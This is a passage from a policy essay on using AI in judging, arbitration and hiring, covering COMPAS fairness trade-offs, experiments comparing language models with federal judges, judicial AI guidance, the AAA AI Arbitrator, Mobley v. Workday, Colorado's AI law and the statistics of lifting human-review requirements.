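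The Wisconsin court thus accepted human review in place of testing. A warning that a tool is untested may make a judge more careful, but it doesn't help the judge tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high. A judge who has read the score also can't easily show that the sentence would have been the same without it.

### Two definitions of a fair score

Also in 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because Black and white defendants who received it reoffended at similar rates.

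Both claims can be true. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if one group reoffends more often, a label that is equally reliable for both groups leads to unequal error rates. The proof uses four quantities for each group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
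- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software labelled low risk.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the software labelled high risk.

Correct high-risk labels make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the false labels, and dividing those by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

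FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first term differs between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The only exception is a score that never raises a false alarm. Suppose there are 3,000 people in each group, the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35:

| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.4) |
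|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 975 | 780 |
| People who don't reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 650 | 520 |
| False-positive rate | 43.3% | 28.9% |

The developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 28.9%, but something else would have to change. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the software would miss 57% of group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it still missed 35%, a high-risk label would be right 69% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. A more accurate score would narrow the gap in false-positive rates. With a PPV of 0.9, they would be 7.2% in group A and 4.8% in group B.

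*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) points out that COMPAS also gave Black defendants more high-risk labels than white defendants, relative to how often each group reoffended. The reoffending rates are themselves open to dispute because arrests depend partly on whom the police stop. A label can therefore predict arrests equally well in both groups without predicting crime equally well.

An auditor therefore can't test whether a score is fair until someone has chosen a standard of fairness. In the 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The right standard depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. If they go to jail, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have reoffended, which is a strong reason to limit differences in the false positive rate between groups.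 If they are only offered drug treatment, it may matter more that the software doesn't miss people who need help. Like an equivalence margin, the standard has to be set before the test, and here a legislature or court should set it.

### A war crimes appeal, decided 100 times

A risk score gives a judge one number, but a language model can read the whole file and write the ruling. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026; first circulated in January 2025) repeated an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal. The case was based on a real prosecution for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The main legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had specifically directed his support towards the crimes.

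Spamann and Klöhn gave each judge a precedent that either supported or undermined the conviction. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or a defiant one who ridiculed the tribunal. His character was supposed to be legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four resulting versions and compared its decisions with those of the judges and of 91 law students from a later experiment. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Several figures are calculated from differences in the paper, so they may be off by a point.

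| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent undermines conviction | Precedent supports conviction, remorseful defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 100% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 91% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 40% |

The judges were more lenient towards the remorseful defendant, whereas GPT-4o and the students treated both defendants much the same. The judges also upheld more convictions when precedent weighed against them, but this may be chance, since only about eight judges saw each version. GPT-4o responded to precedent, but it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that precedent undermined. Posner and Saran suggest that it may be biased towards upholding decisions.

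No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a defendant who read the opinion would not have learned that it had influenced the verdict. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their verdicts, which GPT-4o never did. However, the judges had only an hour, and in real cases judges have clerks and more time.

The models' behaviour depended on the prompts and settings the researchers used. Telling GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy didn't make it do so, but when they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. GPT-4.1 tended to follow precedent at one temperature setting and to go against it at another.

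In 12 of 14 repeat tests with other models or settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some newer models did respond to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the cues about character because it worked partly from summaries. That explanation is doubtful, because they report that the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

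### A car accident and a cap on damages

War crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, turned to an ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. In it, a passenger was badly injured in a car accident, and a court valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000.

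The judge must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must use the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both the passenger and the driver lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

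In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters counted as correct. The judges did so 52% of the time, or 61% if each version of the case counts equally. Sympathy for one party had no significant effect on the judges, but they seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied it, although it applied in 46% of their cases under the experimenters' reading of the law.

Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time, while GPT-4.1 did so in half of its runs. GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, possibly because it assumed that the law of the parties' home state always applies. The overall figure of 50% doesn't show such an implicit assumption. A tester would find it only by separating the cases where it matches the law from those where it doesn't.

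A perfect score in one narrow dispute is also limited evidence about performance in others. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal questions when asked them more than once.

### Whether a judge should ignore sympathy

Both experiments assume legal formalism, the view that good judging means applying the rules regardless of sympathy or whether the result seems just. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to morality and policy, and many realists think judges should.

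Formalists can point to the harm discretion does to people whom judges dislike. In the war crimes experiment, the remorseful defendant was a Croat and the defiant one a Serb, so nationality may have influenced the judges' leniency. Posner and Saran also describe a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only flight risk. In it, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a statistical model could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime, partly because many judges considered factors that the law excluded.

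Realists can respond with a good example from the damages experiment. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap as unconstitutional. A court that had always applied such caps mechanically would not have reached that result. Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure in the South Dakota cases was an error, because the state's standard lets judges weigh several connections to a state. If they are right, GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects the experimenters' reading of the law.

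Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like students and few people would prefer students to professionals. This is not a strong argument, because students may be worse at most of a judge's work and still be right to ignore a defendant's charm. They also concede that there is no objective standard for who decided better.

Whether sympathy is relevant depends on the legal question. Remorse has little to do with whether someone aided a crime, but many legal systems allow judges to consider it at sentencing, where a model that ignored it would misapply the law. Each kind of decision therefore needs its own target. A model trained or tested to match judges' past rulings would learn their unstated sympathies as well as the law.

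### What judges may not delegate

In a survey of 112 US federal judges, 60% said they had used at least one AI tool for judicial work, though only 17% used one weekly and 5% daily, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. A fifth formally prohibited AI in their chambers. The results should be reasonably representative because the researchers drew a random sample, as Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) explains.

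In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case included invented quotations. Judge Henry Wingate's temporary restraining order in a Mississippi case named people who weren't parties and misquoted the state law at issue. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for the opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the order, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. In both cases, lawyers for a party noticed the mistakes, which someone without a lawyer might have missed.

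Official guidance draws the line at the decision itself:

- **England and Wales.** Guidance from October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify.
- **United States.** The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and recommends that users independently verify AI output.
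- **China.** In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not replace judges' decisions however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference.

China's ban on unsupervised decisions is permanent, because no test result could lift it. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the court quoted Grassley's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

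It is harder to say when help with a draft becomes delegation. A judge who asks an AI for a draft, reads it and signs it keeps the formal power to decide, but may defer to the draft as other reviewers do. Writing down a provisional decision first would help the judge, as it would other reviewers.

### An arbitrator's award that AI drafts first

Arbitrators settle disputes privately, usually because the parties agreed to arbitration in a contract. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US provider, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. According to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, the AAA trained it on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases. Both parties must agree to use it.

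The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The AI analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and can give it feedback.
3. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it as needed and issues the final version.

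Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises, although the association says that a human always decides. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell what the arbitrator changed. This is human review if the arbitrator goes back to the evidence and could reach a different result, but unsupervised use if the arbitrator only checks that the draft reads well.

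There is little evidence yet of how well the process works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA's website reports "early results" of cases finishing 20–25% faster at a cost at least 35% lower, but doesn't give the number of cases. In February the AAA had claimed a reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would be 40–50% faster. Neither claim is about whether the awards are correct.

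In a Québec case, the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot relied on AI without the parties' agreement. He ruled in August 2025 for the health authorities in their dispute with an association of care homes. AI had invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The Québec Superior Court annulled the award on April 22, 2026, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days (Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) gives the dates).

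The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated his decision to software and so had not followed the procedure that the parties had chosen. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the court rejected the losing side's public policy argument, because an arbitrator's legal error is not a reason to annul an award.

US courts might be less willing to step in. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case, but a federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that an invented citation alone would probably not suffice to overturn an award. In January 2026 California's Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

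### The claim to a human judge

The Québec parties had chosen a human decision-maker. Some scholars argue that people in court are owed one even if a machine would be more accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that those who judge others in a democracy should be open to judgment themselves. A human judge can imagine being the defendant and could one day become one, whereas a machine has nothing to lose under the law it applies.

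Posner and Saran doubt that voters or political leaders would tolerate judgment by a machine they can't influence through appointments. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that humans must make the final decision.

These arguments don't depend on the machine making mistakes, so better test results can't answer them. Anyone who accepts them should want a permanent ban on AI judges rather than a restriction that ends after testing. An argument that relies on judges giving honest reasons is weaker, because the judges in the war crimes experiment also left out something that had influenced them.

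The main reply is that many people never get a human judge in practice. Someone owed $2,000 may not be able to afford a lawyer or wait two years for a hearing. beSpacific's *All rise for JudgeGPT* quotes an article in The Verge, which observed that the AAA's tool would make mistakes, as judges do, but would not be overworked like many of them. A fairly accurate machine could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise give up the claim.

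Posner and Saran suggest a compromise in which AI resolves low-stakes disputes with mechanical rules and human judges can review its decisions. This would preserve the claim to a human judge only if the losing party could afford the review and the judge looked at the case afresh. A judge who only asked whether the AI's decision was reasonable would leave most decisions in place.

Consent is another possible answer, but it is more convincing in some disputes than in others. Two construction companies with lawyers can compare the AI Arbitrator with the ordinary process and choose the cheaper one. The AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where people often accept arbitration in standard terms long before one arises. An employee who signed such a clause on the first day of work has hardly chosen to let software make a preliminary decision about their dismissal.

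## How much evidence should lift the restriction, and who must supply it

For most decisions in hiring, credit and medicine, the restriction is meant to be temporary, so someone has to decide how many cases to check, what error rate to accept and who does the checking. Better test results can't resolve the objection that a defendant is owed a human judge.

### How many error-free cases are enough

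Suppose reviewers check *n* of an AI system's decisions and find no harmful errors. If the true rate of harmful errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

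| Cases checked, with no harmful errors | Highest error rate the result allows |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that makes no harmful errors in 250 test cases could still harm 12 people in every 1,000. Showing that the rate of harmful errors is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases if reviewers find one such error, and about 6,300 if they find two.

The bound applies to the average case, and a small group can fare much worse. If 5% of an employer's 3,000 test applicants have a disability, the clean result includes only 150 disabled applicants, and the upper bound for that group is 2%. To lower it to 0.1%, the employer would need 3,000 disabled applicants. At their usual share, that means 60,000 applicants in all, so the employer would do better to collect extra cases from the group.

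Utah's prescription pilot requires full review for 250 patients and covers 192 drugs, so with one review per patient, each drug gets an average of 1.3 reviews. Even if every drug were equally likely to come up, about 52 would get no review, and real requests cluster on common drugs, so more would probably be missed. For a drug reviewed once without error, the state could say with 95% confidence only that the AI's error rate is no higher than 95%. If the AI were always wrong about a drug that accounts for one request in 200, there would be a 29% chance that none of the 250 reviews included that drug. The state could group drugs by the type of mistake it wants to catch, such as renewing a drug when the patient's kidneys have weakened. With ten groups and 300 error-free reviews in each, it could show with 95% confidence for each group that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

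A pass mark should also allow for chance. The other Utah pilot requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, so a company with four disagreements would pass even though its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the company could have no more than one disagreement.

These figures are valid only if reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they notice only 30% of them, the error rate could be as high as 4%, rather than 1.2%, after 250 cases with no detected errors.

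### Better than what?

No number of error-free cases can prove that a system never makes a harmful error. A deployer that had to prove this could never reduce human review, even if its staff made far more mistakes than the software.

Comparing the AI with the current human process is more reasonable, but the deployer has to measure that process too. Few employers know how many good applicants their recruiters reject. To find out, they would need recruiters and software to judge the same applicants separately, and someone else to determine which judgments were right. This standard is also easier for careless employers to meet, because poor software could match poor recruiters.

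Counting errors can mislead as well. Suppose a clinic compares its staff with an AI system on 10,000 prescription renewals:

| | Minor errors (an unnecessary appointment) | Serious errors (a hospital stay) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| AI | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The AI makes half as many errors but puts 30 more patients in hospital. If a serious error does *w* times as much harm as a minor one, the totals are:

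- **Staff:** 280 + 20w
- **AI:** 100 + 50w

The staff's errors and the AI's do equal harm when *w* is 6. The clinic doesn't need an exact weight, because almost nobody would say a hospital stay is less than six times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. With a weight of 50, the staff's errors come to 1,280 units of harm and the AI's to 2,600.

A small trial would probably miss the difference between an AI that makes serious errors in 0.5% of cases and staff who make them in 0.2%. In 250 cases, the AI would make one or two serious errors, and the staff would make one or none. Detecting the difference takes about 6,000 cases each for the AI and the staff, using the same convention as for detection floors.

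A harm-weighted threshold is the best of the three standards, but the deployer should also cap serious errors, both overall and in each group. Without these caps, enough saved appointments could outweigh any number of hospital stays in the total, and all the serious errors could fall on one group of patients. Patients or applicants should help set the weights, because a deployer suffers little of the harm from wrongly refusing someone.

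### Changes that void a result

Test results apply to the configured system that produced them. Earlier experiments show how each of these changes can make them unreliable:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model gives qualified people lower scores, and the old cutoff rejects them | Accuracy, paired-input tests and the choice of cutoff |
| Prompt | A sentence telling the model to be highly selective brings back a racial gap | Paired-input tests with the full prompt |
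| Output format | A model treats two groups alike in ratings but not when it must choose between people | Tests in the new format, with cases in different orders |
| Population | A screener tested on office workers marks warehouse applicants down for short résumés | Checks of the target, accuracy and group differences on the new applicants |

A new cutoff, data source or set of permissions can matter as much as a new model. But if every edit required thousands of new reviews, deployers would put off fixing known faults. A quicker first step is to run saved cases through the old and new versions several times and examine those whose decisions change. If 40 of 3,000 decisions change, reviewers need to read only those 40. This doesn't work for a new population, because the saved cases don't include it.

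The deployer also has to know when the model has changed. Colorado requires employers to keep compliance records for at least three years, and *Colorado's New AI Law*, from Venable, notes that these records may include version identifiers and changelogs. A deployer that uses a commercial model should stay on one version if the provider allows it. If the provider replaces the model without warning, the deployer should bring back human review until it has run the comparison.

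### Monitoring after release

Once a system works unsupervised, the deployer can still pick a random sample of its cases each month and have people judge them without seeing the AI's answer. The sample should include both approvals and refusals.

Suppose the deployer has accepted an error rate of 1%, checks 100 decisions a month and restores human review if it finds four or more errors. While the rate stays at 1%, about 2% of months will produce a false alarm, or one every four or five years. If the rate jumps to 5%, the check has a 74% chance of catching it in the first month. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is 14%, so the deployer should also add up the results over longer periods.

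Some events should restore human review without waiting for errors to accumulate, such as a serious error of a kind the tests were supposed to have ruled out, or a sudden change in who is applying. The deployer should write these triggers down before the restriction is lifted, because afterwards it will be saving money on review and will have a reason not to restore it.

Restoring human review also requires people who can take over. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters can't replace them in a week, and those it has kept may be out of practice. The monthly checks help because a few people keep judging cases for themselves.

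### Who should run the tests

Nobody has both full access and a good incentive to report bad results:

| Tester | What it can examine | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's internals and results from many customers | It wants to sell the product and may not know a customer's prompt or applicants |
| Deployer | Its own prompt, cutoff, applicants and later outcomes | It wants the savings, and bad results could help someone sue |
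| Independent auditor | Whatever the client provides | The client usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It often has few staff and little technical expertise |

In the job applicants' case against Workday, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on May 29, 2026, to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had selected it and the tests were done for legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by issuing an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias.

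The plaintiffs also asked for data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler found that Workday did not control that data, although some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. The plaintiffs therefore could not see Workday's tests or get the data from Workday to run their own. They did win access to the workforce reports that Workday files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

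Workday says "we rigorously test our products" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claim may be true, but applicants cannot check it. Lawyers at Duane Morris recommend that other companies also run bias tests under legal counsel to keep the tests privileged. This is sensible advice for a client, but privileged tests are no use as public evidence.

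A deployer that wants to reduce human review should therefore have to give a regulator its test results, including failures. This would probably also weaken a claim of privilege, since one of Beeler's reasons was that Workday had not submitted its data to a regulator.

Several parties can share the testing. The developer is best placed to test the model's internals and common configurations, because it can test them once for all its customers. The deployer has to test the system with its own prompt, applicants and reviewers. An outside auditor should choose the cases and keep the right answers secret, so that nobody can tune the system to them. The regulator can set the standard and repeat a few tests itself.

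Employers may need a reason to run independent bias audits. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers should get credit for these audits if they fix the problems they find (*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026).

### Vendor liability in *Mobley v. Workday*

A vendor has a stronger reason to test if it has to pay for the harm its software does. In the July 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it had acted as an agent of employers. Two rulings by Judge Rita Lin in 2026 strengthened the applicants' position:

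- **March 6.** Job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reports. Workday had argued that the law gave such protection only to people who already had jobs.
- **June 22.** Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, and its liability doesn't depend on the employer's. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe this ruling in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The law can protect applicants in other states too, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters.

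In June, Lin also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools penalise signs of illness, such as medical leave. The claim concerns an implicit assumption, because the tools could do this even if no employer had set up the software to take health into account.

These rulings decide which claims can go ahead. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

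In its November reply, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny, it also argued that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because with about 13 applications for every offer, rejection or silence is the usual outcome everywhere. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants got interviews at the two sets of employers.

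The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete. Their expert didn't analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. The hearing in March 2027 will decide whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group, which matters because few people could afford this kind of case alone.

Goldfarb told Giella that claims against vendors don't take the employer "off the hook", so employers would still be responsible for their own decisions if the plaintiffs win. This division of responsibility is good because the vendor controls the model and the employer controls its use.

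### Colorado: from testing first to explaining afterwards

Colorado's 2024 law would have required much of this work before deployment. It imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Employers, lenders and others would have needed a risk management programme, impact assessments before and during use, and continuing tests.

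Colorado legislators introduced a replacement for the state's AI law on May 1, 2026, and the governor signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old law was to take effect. Venable attributes the change to sustained political and legal pressure, both local and national, and describes the old obligations as "exceedingly broad". Jackson Lewis' *Colorado's New AI Law Shifts Employer Accountability* describes the new law as shifting accountability from systems to individual decisions. The new law relies on notice, explanation and human review on request, and doesn't require a bias audit or a validation study.

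One argument for requiring explanations rather than impact assessments is that an explanation goes to the person who was denied the job or loan, whereas an assessment can be a long document that nobody outside the company reads. The law firm Jackson Lewis also expects the new records to make inconsistent decisions easier to detect. But detecting them requires comparing many records, and a rejected applicant sees only one. The attorney general could compare them, but the budget for the work covers less than half of one employee's time.

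Businesses still found the new duties too heavy. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to several parts of the October draft rules:

- **Influence.** The draft presumed that software had influenced a decision if its output was "consistent with the outcome". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion would trigger the presumption, so Crenshaw argued that it penalised accurate software and discouraged human review.
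- **Sources.** Companies would have to name the data brokers, schools and other sources behind a decision. Crenshaw thought that categories should be enough, because companies may be unable to trace everything a vendor uses.
- **Scores.** Applicants could obtain their final scores. The Chamber warned that people might use these to work out how a model operates and commit fraud.
- **Costs.** The state had not published an estimate of what compliance would cost.

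AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, said that companies might have as little as two months to prepare after the rules were settled. In that time they would have to find qualified reviewers, train them and give them access to the evidence.

The complaints about time and tracing are fair. The objection to disclosing scores is harder to accept, because an applicant who sees only the underlying data can't tell what the software inferred from it.

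Consumer groups wanted some of the earlier duties back. In *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), EPIC, CFA and Fairplay asked Colorado to require a risk assessment before deployment, as California's privacy regulations do for significant decisions. They wanted notices to state how much weight the software gives to different information, what data its developer trained it on, and how the company keeps testing it. They also asked the state to rarely let companies avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within 60 days, because by then the job or apartment has usually gone to someone else.

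The Consumer Federation of America (2024) asked that consumers and local district attorneys be able to go to court, but the 2026 law gives neither that power. In October, Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

The risk assessment is the closest of these requests to the restriction, and it would protect people who never read a notice. But a company can assess a risk on paper without measuring it. An assessment of the hospital software that used spending to predict illness would have helped only if it had required comparing patients' scores with their health.

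### The case against restricting first

A restriction can also harm people. If a clinic must wait a year for an eye specialist to check an AI system's results, some patients will miss screening, as most of the young people with diabetes did when their clinic referred them to a specialist.

Waiting for proof about the software also leaves decisions to biased people, and the restriction requires no such proof about recruiters. In the largest field experiment, large US employers were still less likely to call back applicants with Black-associated names, whereas most newer language models showed no such preference in a similar test.

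Testing is hardest for small firms. At ten minutes a case, 3,000 reviews take 500 hours. An employer with 100,000 applications a year can manage that, but one with 300 a year would need a decade just to collect the cases. Large companies could then automate decisions that their smaller competitors still had to supervise.

The most serious objection is that passing the tests may show little about whether a system works. New York's audits don't measure accuracy, and language models can recognise an obvious fairness test. Sellers mentions Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out particular groups. If a deployer can buy a certificate without learning whether its system works, the restriction adds cost and false confidence.

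### Repeated errors and late remedies

The main reply is that software repeats its errors. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, about six in a million qualified applicants would be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use one screener that misjudges the same people every time, that number rises to 300,000 in a million. Recruiters share prejudices too, so the real difference is smaller, but few recruiters judge applicants for hundreds of companies, as a single screener can.

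People harmed in this way often can't tell. A rejected applicant doesn't see who else applied or how the software scored them. *Transparency and Accountability in AI-Driven Decisions*, a document on the Colorado legislature's website, says companies also have strong incentives to hide their use of automated decisions. Since 2025, New York has required employers to disclose whether mass layoffs are related to AI. Giella reports that no employer's notice cited AI in the following year. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but the law relies on companies to report themselves, so some may have failed to disclose its role.

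Remedies after the fact are slow, even for people who suspect a problem. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023. More than four years will have passed before a judge hears arguments about whether others can join him in a class action, and the court will still not have decided whether the software discriminated.

Small firms need a cheaper way to supply evidence, such as relying on a developer's full test of a standard configuration and adding a short check on their own applicants. Deployers should test their human decision process on the same cases, so that the restriction doesn't keep a worse process in place. While the restriction applies, they can also gather evidence by running the AI in the background as people make the decisions. If existing tests certify little, that is a reason to demand better ones. If no practical test can distinguish good systems from bad ones, the restriction becomes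 a permanent ban, and its supporters should justify it on those terms.

Whether to wait depends largely on how bad an untested system might be and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 70% chance that its system would make 30 fewer serious errors a year than its staff, and a 30% chance that it would make 200 more. Releasing it immediately would add an expected 39 serious errors in the first year:

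0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 30 = 39

If monitoring would stop a bad system after three months, it would cause 50 extra errors instead of 200, and immediate release would prevent an expected six:

0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 30 = −6

Lifting the restriction early is easier to defend when errors soon become obvious, as when software approves a routine payment for the wrong amount and the customer complains. Employers and lenders rarely learn what became of the people they turned away, so early release is harder to defend for job rejections and loan refusals.
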